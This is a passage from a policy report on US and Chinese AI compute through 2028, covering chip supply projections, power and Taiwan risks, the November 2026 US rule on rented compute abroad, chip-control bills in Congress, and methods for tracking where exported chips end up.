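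| Millions of H100e | Strict controls | H200 sales and unrestricted renting |
|---|---|---|
| China, late 2026 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Chips made in China, 2027–2028 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| H200s bought | 0 | +3.5 |
| Change in chips rented abroad | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Chips smuggled | 0 | +1.4 |
| China, end of 2028 | 6.6 | 19.3 |
| United States, end of 2028 | 137 | 123 |
| US lead | 21 times | 6 times |

The American total is lower in the looser case because chips that go to Chinese users are not available to Americans. Each newly made H200 that goes to a Chinese user reduces the supply to American buyers by the 1.7 H100e calculated earlier.

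The United States stays first under both the looser policy and strict controls. The looser policy roughly preserves its present lead of six or seven times, and strict controls more than triple it. Even under the looser policy, China would need another 100 million H100e to catch up, about as much as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in all of 2028. Renting makes more difference than H200 sales because Chinese companies can rent the newest chips, while the H200 is old.

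The projected lead of 21 times assumes perfect enforcement, which is why it is higher than Rhodium Group's. If smuggling continued and Chinese companies kept half their rented chips, the lead would be 16 times. The estimate of China's starting stock could also be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly 1.1 million H100e if they were all H100s, and more if many were Blackwells. The Institute for Progress's breakdown implies about 0.9 million smuggled H100e.

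The US could also allow sales of better chips than the H200 to China. Trump has suggested selling China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%, which IFP estimates would be 12 to 17 times as powerful as the H20. That comparison appears to use 4-bit arithmetic. In the 8-bit format used to calculate H100-equivalents, such a chip would equal about 1.1 to 1.6 H100s. If China bought the same number of these chips instead of H200s, the US would still have nearly six times as much compute as China.

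### Power and permits

The American figures depend on companies having enough power to run the chips they buy. Heffernan, an investment commentator, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028. Europe 2031 estimates that all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. But the forecast shortfall is the difference between what companies would like to build and what the grid can supply, so it doesn't mean that 49 gigawatts of chips will sit idle.

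Even a severe power shortage would leave the United States ahead. If half of the chips it adds in 2027 and 2028 never got power, its lead in the worked projection would be 13-fold under strict controls and fourfold under the looser policy. So far, chip supply has limited compute more than power has. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption", according to CNAS (2026).

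A shortage of power in the United States would mostly send chips to other countries that are allowed to buy them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, excluding China. Getting from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay costs the American data centre $543 million because the owner loses a year of revenue from expensive chips, while a doubling of its electricity price costs $441 million.

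With that delay, the United States would fall from first to fifth in the ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking measures how profitable a typical project would be, so it can't be used to predict how much compute each country will hold. But it suggests that slow permits and grid connections would reduce the US share, and that little of the lost share would go to China.

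China, by contrast, has ample electricity but too few chips. Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest, and reports that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. His own estimate weakens that argument, at least for 2028, because by the end of 2026 all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. Extra electricity lets Huawei compensate for weak, power-hungry chips by using more of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of the memory needed to finish them.

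### A war over Taiwan

Nearly all the compute the United States is adding depends on Taiwan. The island makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, and even those made in the United States go there for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. American alternatives will take years. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that one of the six factories TSMC plans in Arizona is operating. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that current projects should raise US chip production capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips.

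Losing Taiwanese chips might still hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply as the United States. The study uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace the effects on both the companies that buy chips directly and the makers of phones, cars and machines further down the supply chain. China's large electronics industry probably explains much of the difference.

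China could suffer more economic damage than the United States from a war over Taiwan and still gain on it in AI compute. The war would cut off Nvidia's main source of processors, while Huawei's would still come from factories on the mainland. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a blockade would make production at those factories harder, but that stopping it would be difficult without bombing them.

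If Taiwan's chip supply stopped at the start of 2028, China would still not hold the most compute that year. In the worked projection, the United States would already have about 65 million H100e. China would have 6.6 million under strict controls, even if its own factories were unaffected. The United States would therefore have about ten times as much compute as China, instead of 21 times.

A long interruption would be more dangerous. American companies would struggle to replace worn-out chips, while Chinese production could keep growing. In an optimistic case for China, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At that rate, China could take first place in the early 2030s, unless factories in the United States and South Korea had replaced much of Taiwan's output by then. China would also have to keep its factories running without foreign parts and servicing.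 American factories would have supply problems too, because they get more than 5% of their equipment and materials and about 90% of the rare earths they need from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

In their latest public assessment, quoted by The Straits Times, US intelligence agencies judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification.

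### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

No third country comes close to first place in these projections, but second place is less certain. Extending the worked projection to all countries gives a world total of roughly 190 million H100e at the end of 2028. Europe's forecast share of 8% would be about 15 million, more than double China's total under strict controls. Under the looser policy, China would be ahead of Europe.

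The United Arab Emirates could also approach China's total, at least when compute is counted by where it is located. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. With the same number of chips per megawatt, the five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would hold about 6 million H100e, and considerably more with newer chips. But the campus is not due until 2030, and a long war in the region could delay it. A delay of a year and a half would drop the Emirates to fourth in the ranking of data-centre locations.

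If the United Arab Emirates imported all the chips that its deal with Washington allows in 2027 and 2028, and all were B200s, the country would host an additional 2.5 million H100 equivalents. American companies would own most of this compute, and G42 would own only about 500,000 H100 equivalents.

The compute that Chinese tenants use in Southeast Asia can be counted as China's or as the host country's. Under the looser policy, 7.8 million of China's 19.3 million H100e would be in other countries, largely Malaysia and its neighbours, so a count by location would leave China with 11.5 million. Under strict controls, these countries would have to find other tenants or do without the chips. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in the region soon after the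 November rule.

South Korea, India, Canada and Brazil have also announced gigawatt-scale projects. Europe 2031 puts these and the Gulf projects at almost 24 gigawatts in total, and therefore forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

### The size of the lead and how long it lasts

The United States will almost certainly hold the most AI compute in 2028, so the dispute in Washington is about how large its lead will be and how long it will last. The formula in the previous section adds 3.25 months to the lead in model ability for each doubling of the compute ratio. A sixfold compute lead corresponds to about 8.5 months, and a 21-fold lead to about 14. The 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for is therefore out of reach under the looser policy, unless something other than compute widens the gap.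 The formula is rough, and it implies that near-perfect enforcement would gain the United States only about half a year.

A half-year lead could still matter a great deal if automated AI research gives the leader a decisive advantage. Rhodium Group sees whether that will happen as the central question in the dispute over export controls. If AI's effects spread gradually, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect, a larger lead in 2028 matters less than whether China still needs American chips afterwards.

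How long the US lead lasts depends increasingly on Chinese chip production. In Rhodium Group's projections, the United States has five times China's compute in 2030 if export controls are loose and Chinese production disappoints, or if controls are strict and Chinese production does well. By then, strong Chinese production could offset most of the advantage the United States had gained from strict controls.

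Memory is the most likely source of a surprise before 2028. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers in 2028 even for HBM4-class memory, the generation used on Nvidia's latest chips. Epoch AI has calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Added to the strict case above, this would cut the American lead from 21 times to about 8 times. The smuggled memory would cost Huawei more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible for smuggled goods. But a breakthrough at CXMT would have a similar effect if SMIC could supply enough processors.

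SMIC may be able to supply many processor dies. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by AEI, a conservative think tank that wants tighter controls, says China has several hundred deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. This is compatible with Epoch AI's less alarming forecast, because an Ascend 950 uses two dies and is worth about half an H100. Four million good dies would therefore make only 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

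Over a longer period, DUV machines matter more than the chips whose export Washington is debating. China imported about 90 of the more advanced DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the number ASML exported. If it keeps buying at that rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade, ChinaTalk reports, citing a projection by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank that supports banning exports of chipmaking tools to China. The think tank also projects that such a ban could leave China making about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. Both projections are uncertain, since few forecasts about chips remain accurate for ten years.

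China is also trying to build its own machines. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC has been testing a DUV machine from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng. But Heffernan notes that a comparable machine announced by another Chinese company in 2023 has never gone into use. EMSNow's *China’s Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* describes a secret state programme to copy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the programme's prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even on the official schedule, the first chips would come too late to add much to China's compute in 2028.

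## The rule on rented compute and the chip bills in Congress, late 2026

In the 2028 projection, rented chips account for more than half of the gap between China's compute under loose controls and under strict ones. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a long-delayed rule on rented chips, days after a scandal at Nvidia brought new pressure to act.

### Megaspeed and the pressure on the Commerce Department

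Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, gives Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to ChinaTalk, it has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of those chips, and the US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) says the company is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China.

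Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. US intelligence reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded and said they were meant to smear Beijing. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry. With President Trump's help, Huang returned to his post after 11 days.

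The scandal drew attention to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whom critics accused of stalling a crackdown on diverted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule, which the bureau still has to enforce, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. This is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and the law firm WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

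### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It controls renting through the chips. Anyone who exports a controlled chip, or passes one on abroad, needs a licence if they know it is going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, added up over all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,832, so:

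12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s would reach the same limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a licence.

A laboratory could still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on V3, which 758 H100s could supply in about five months if they ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. But V3 dates from 2024, and in 2026 Moonshot was looking for clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips.

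Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up sites that share work over a network. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, finds it unresolved whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each customer, one building could serve twenty small Chinese companies without a licence.

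A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, including Hong Kong. The same test applies to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Intermediate subsidiaries in Singapore or the Cayman Islands do not change the result. AnJie Broad notes that Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders do not by themselves make a company Chinese. The rule also covers compute that a data centre provides "for" a restricted company through an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this includes compute provided to a third-country customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

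| Arrangement | Licence needed under the limit on rented compute? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian data centre rents 5,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| The same data centre rents it 500 H100s and has no other Chinese customers | No |
| A Singaporean company rents 5,000 H100s and trains a model for a laboratory in Beijing | Yes |
| A Malaysian data centre rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company that uses them only to rank videos | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
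| A data centre in Virginia rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No |

The last row shows a large gap. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but until then, a Chinese laboratory that loses its chips in Malaysia could look for replacements in the United States.

Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. The duty continues after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre that starts with American tenants and later adds a Chinese tenant above the limit needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule.

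### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the AI that online shops and video apps use to choose what to show each user. The definition covers tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, but excludes anything that generates new content.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs a great deal of compute for this purpose, and it is also one of China's leading AI developers. The same chips can rank videos and train language models, so BIS will have to decide what evidence shows that a cluster only ranks videos. Chris McGuire, quoted by ChinaTalk, said that a broad reading of the exemption could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk believes that ByteDance is the main customer at the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, so BIS's decision could determine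 whether much of the compute the rule targets is exempt.

### Five countries and the chip factories

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to use them for. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding these chips to a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

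BIS can add more countries. It also threatens to impose import restrictions on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, lower their standing in the US export system and blacklist the companies involved. Malaysia's trade minister had already said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

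The rule also concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. BIS had already told foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. ChinaTalk describes a loophole that let these companies clear a Chinese designer's chip by certifying it themselves. The new rule removes some of the ways they could do this. Holland & Knight notes that it also hurts designers from countries outside a list of allies, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

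TSMC and Samsung have paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to eventually allow most phone chips, but BIS has become very slow at processing licences, and a phone maker can't wait long for its main processor.

### Existing leases and the February deadline

Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance released on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said officials would review requests case by case, Lin reports. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS has published no criteria for its decisions.

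A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint says operators that neither get a licence nor drop their Chinese customers face fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist. The only penalty in the rule's clause on this is "future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says important questions remain open about which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

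BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says the rule covered any data centre where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the compute, and it asks violators to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned renting and companies had good reason to think it was allowed. The 50% threshold may explain why Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers.

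BIS's legal authority is also open to doubt, since it had long advised that such rentals were not exports and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress hasn't passed. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without a new law. BIS's authority is probably strongest when a chip changes hands, and weakest when the chips have been in the same data center for two years and the rule applies only because of who is renting them.

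### How much the rule could delay China

ChinaTalk has modelled the rule's effect as months of compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad.

By ChinaTalk's figures, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every further 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops. The projection in the previous section gives a similar result. Under the looser policy, China's compute grows from 4.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in October 2026 to 19.3 million at the end of 2028, doubling about every 12.6 months. Without the 7.8 million H100e it rents, China would have 11.5 million at the end of 2028, about nine months later than it would otherwise reach that level. That is a little under one month for each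 10 percentage points of rented compute stopped. ChinaTalk's figure is probably somewhat higher because rented chips make up a larger share of large clusters than of the total.

The delay also grows over time, because the rule blocks future leases as well as current ones. By the same calculation, losing every rented chip in October 2026 would have set China back only about four and a half months.

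How much the rule actually stops is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's model and accounts for about half of the spread in its results. It depends on how much rented compute the rule legally covers, how much of that BIS then licenses, and how much continues illegally. A simple way to combine them is:

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share licensed) × (1 − share leaked)

If the rule covers 95% of the rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest continues through intermediaries, the rule stops 57% of the rented compute (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75). At 1.1 months of delay for each tenth stopped, the total delay is about 6.3 months, so Chinese companies would end 2028 with the compute they would otherwise have had in late June.

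| Enforcement (illustrative) | Covered | Licensed | Leaked | Stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 10% | 81% | about 9 months |
| Middling | 95% | 20% | 25% | 57% | about 6 months |
| Lax, with a broad recommender exemption | 60% | 50% | 40% | 18% | about 2 months |

The rule's text is the same in all three rows, but BIS's reading of the exemption varies. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule covers nearly all of the visible rented compute that Chinese labs could use for leading models, so the result depends mostly on licensing and leakage.

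ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese models to be smaller than the gap in compute, because Chinese laboratories can learn from American models or steal them. In the middle case, China would lose about 4.4 million of its 19.3 million H100e. By the earlier formula, that would lengthen the American lead in models by only a little over a month. The formula uses national totals, though, and a laboratory that rents most of its training compute could fall behind by much more.

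Enforcement will require officers abroad. Only eight US export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, including one for all of Southeast Asia. According to Mint, the number is due to reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds them. Malaysia and Thailand are each due to get an officer. Inspections can still fail. In December 2025 an officer asked to see a company's Nvidia servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse and, according to an indictment, was shown dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones.

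### First effects in China and Southeast Asia

Zhipu and Moonshot have reportedly faced delays, and larger companies have also warned of slower progress. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly have to train its Qwen models on chips from its own chip designer, T-Head.

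Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the rule to hurt pretraining most, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He thinks the American defences against distillation will have an effect sooner, because answers copied from another model mostly help with the later stages of training.

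Some workarounds are available. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The limit on rented compute applies there too, but neither country is among the five where each shipment now needs a licence. Beijing could also let in more of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

In Malaysia, the local arm of the Dubai data-centre company Damac cancelled a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect. It had announced the deal only four days earlier, and it lost its deposit. A person familiar with the matter said Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. Damac did not answer the newspaper's questions, but the rule probably prompted the cancellation.

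Companies have put more than $30 billion into data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it for Chinese tenants. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, thinks only American companies could fill the space. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026. It now wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Some operators had written their Chinese contracts so that they could end service if US rules changed. If operators have to cut their prices to attract tenants, American laboratories will get cheap compute at the same time as China loses it.

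But people in the industry also told the newspaper that some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. An American officer could at least ask to visit the building where a leased chip was kept, but Washington has no control over a chip once it is smuggled into China.

### Beijing's response and the move to Chinese chips

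On 17 November China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the rule, arguing that it interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted chip supply chains. The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted industry analysts who said tighter controls would partly restrict access to advanced computing but could speed up the shift to domestic chips. One of them, Xiang Ligang, accepted that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

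Critics of export controls, including Huang, use the same point about domestic chips to argue against the controls. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

A market share can rise without much growth in supply. If China got 40 Chinese processors and 60 foreign ones in one year, then 45 Chinese and 5 foreign in another, the Chinese share would rise from 40% to 90% while the total fell by half. New customers can't raise Huawei's output until the company has more memory and factory capacity.

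The objection is stronger for software and over longer periods. Chinese developers had avoided some of the trouble of training on Huawei's Ascend chips by renting Nvidia chips in Johor. With fewer chips to rent, more developers will have to find and fix the faults in Huawei's systems. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

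### The AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act

Congress was meanwhile working on three bills to write tighter controls into law. The AI Overwatch Act, from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Bloomberg's Eastland. It would also give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. Banks had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act.

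The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because BIS permits nothing better than the H200 and Trump has repeatedly said China should not have Blackwells. It would mainly stop a president from changing his mind, as Trump did over the H20 and has suggested doing with a slower Blackwell. But if the ban began at the end of 2026 and lasted only the minimum 18 months, it could lapse in mid-2028, the year many of its supporters consider decisive.

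The bill also has provisions on rented chips in overseas data centres. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had added them. They could settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority, and they would be harder for a later administration to drop than a rule would be.

The Match Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, would restrict which chipmaking machines the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first have a period to negotiate with the allied governments. After that, the administration would have to impose the controls itself on goods made abroad. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a lot to lose by agreeing to the restrictions.

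An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current text requires them to get US permission. The machines need regular maintenance, so this leaves another important decision to officials. The act would have little effect on China's compute in 2028, but over ten years it could matter more than the other two bills.

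The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.

### The defence bill on 4 December

Supporters attached all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version already contained them. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that House and Senate leaders then agreed to keep the bills in the final text, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on Thursday 3 December. Shortly afterwards he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

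Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill at this stage in 2025, when the White House backed Nvidia's lobbying against it. In 2026 the White House had contributed language to the AI Overwatch Act and given technical advice on the Match Act, but Trump had not publicly endorsed any of the three bills. If the bills are dropped this time, they are likely to return in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, strongly supports the chip provisions. As of 4 December, the final text of the defence bill was unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it.

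## Tracking where exported chips are

A company that applies for an export licence tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will receive its chips, where, and for what purpose. But once the chips arrive, the buyer can resell them, as can each later owner, and the licence file still shows the first address. The Chip Security Act, the third of the bills attached to the defence package, is meant to address this problem.

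BIS can inspect exported chips in person, but it has had very few officers abroad, and prosecutors say dummy servers fooled one of them. With so little first-hand information, people in Washington could not agree on whether smuggling was a problem. In spring 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that his company's AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called smuggling "just a fact" and feared that the cases his bureau caught were "just the tip of the iceberg", according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill.

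The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to settle such disputes from paperwork. In November 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes about 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia did not find. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. If any servers had to be moved, the original shipping papers would not show where they went.

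### Measuring distance by delay

Supporters of tracking want the evidence to come from the chip. The method they discuss most is ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, and a chip that holds a secret cryptographic key. The check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
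2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that key could have produced.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = delay × speed of light ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets a correct reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 × 300 ÷ 2 = 750 km away. It can't be in mainland China, because the nearest point there is roughly 2,200 km from Singapore and a reply would take at least 15 milliseconds.

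The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. A reply in 5 milliseconds over fibre probably came from less than 500 km away. The server still calculates the limit from the full speed of light, so that it holds whatever route the signal took.

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. A chip in Johor on a congested network might take 20 milliseconds to answer, which would only place it within 3,000 km, a range that includes southern China. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, since a single fast one is enough. Slow signing is harder to deal with. If the chip took 10 milliseconds to sign, it would fail the Singapore test even if it were in the room next to the server. The server could subtract a standard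 signing time, but the distance limit would then depend on the accuracy of that figure.

Landmark servers also have to be close to the chips. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a signal over fibre takes at least 14 milliseconds to get there and back. Ordinary detours add delay, which would extend the chip's possible location into China. A server in Bangkok solves this. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a local server would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China.

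The method's precision depends on the same numbers. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). With a single server, that requires a reply within about half a millisecond, although several servers can narrow the area by overlapping their circles. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claims only country-level precision. Even that is optimistic where borders are close together, since the 750 km circle around Singapore also includes Johor in Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam. This hardly matters for export enforcement, where the main question is whether the chip has gone to China.

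### What a location check misses

Dorsey points out that a cheat can add delay to a signal but can't remove it. Someone who receives the challenge in Singapore and forwards it to a chip in Shenzhen only makes the reply later. But the test measures the distance to whatever holds the key. If a smuggler extracted the key from the chip, or tampered with the hardware so that something else could answer for it, a quick reply would no longer locate the chip. The test's reliability therefore depends heavily on how well the designer has protected the key, and smugglers who can sell a server for several times its normal price have good reason to attack it.

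A simpler response is to disconnect the chip from the network. The server then receives no response, but this also happens when a chip breaks, sits in storage or works in an air-gapped data centre (one with no outside network connection), so someone has to investigate. Meanwhile, a smuggled chip keeps working, because a location check doesn't disable it.

The check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor passes every test whether it serves a laboratory in Beijing or an American bank. This is a large omission, since China probably gets more compute from rented chips than from smuggled ones. The check also doesn't show what a chip is calculating.

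Still, location checks could support BIS's November rule on renting, which may tempt some small operators to smuggle their chips into China. If those chips had to respond to a local server every day, BIS could learn within days that a cluster had gone missing.

### Audits, attestations and registries

An on-site audit works for any chip, including old ones and those in air-gapped buildings, and the auditor doesn't have to count every chip. If 2% of the chips at a site were missing, an auditor who looked for 150 serial numbers chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). The cost per chip is higher at smaller sites. If a visit cost $20,000, it would add $1 per chip at a site with 20,000 chips and $200 per chip at a company with 100. The smuggling trade includes many small sellers and shell companies, which are the most expensive to audit per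 chip.

Audits also show only what was on site that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled and unannounced visits for this reason. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is practical, and the dummy servers support it.

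In an attestation, a company certifies that it still has all its chips. This costs little and is fairly reliable when a large cloud company runs its own data centre and would lose a great deal by lying. An attestation from a small reseller is much less reliable. An American headquarters doesn't guarantee honesty either, as the charges against Supermicro's employees suggest.

A registry lists each chip's serial number, location and current user. It can't detect a false entry by itself, but if a chip turns up in Shenzhen, officials can look up the last registered user and ask what happened. Other tracking methods, such as audits and landmark servers, also need a record of where each chip is supposed to be.

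| Method | Cost | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Low per chip once the software and servers exist | Connected chips that can sign a reply | Good at ruling out distant places, but silent chips need follow-up |
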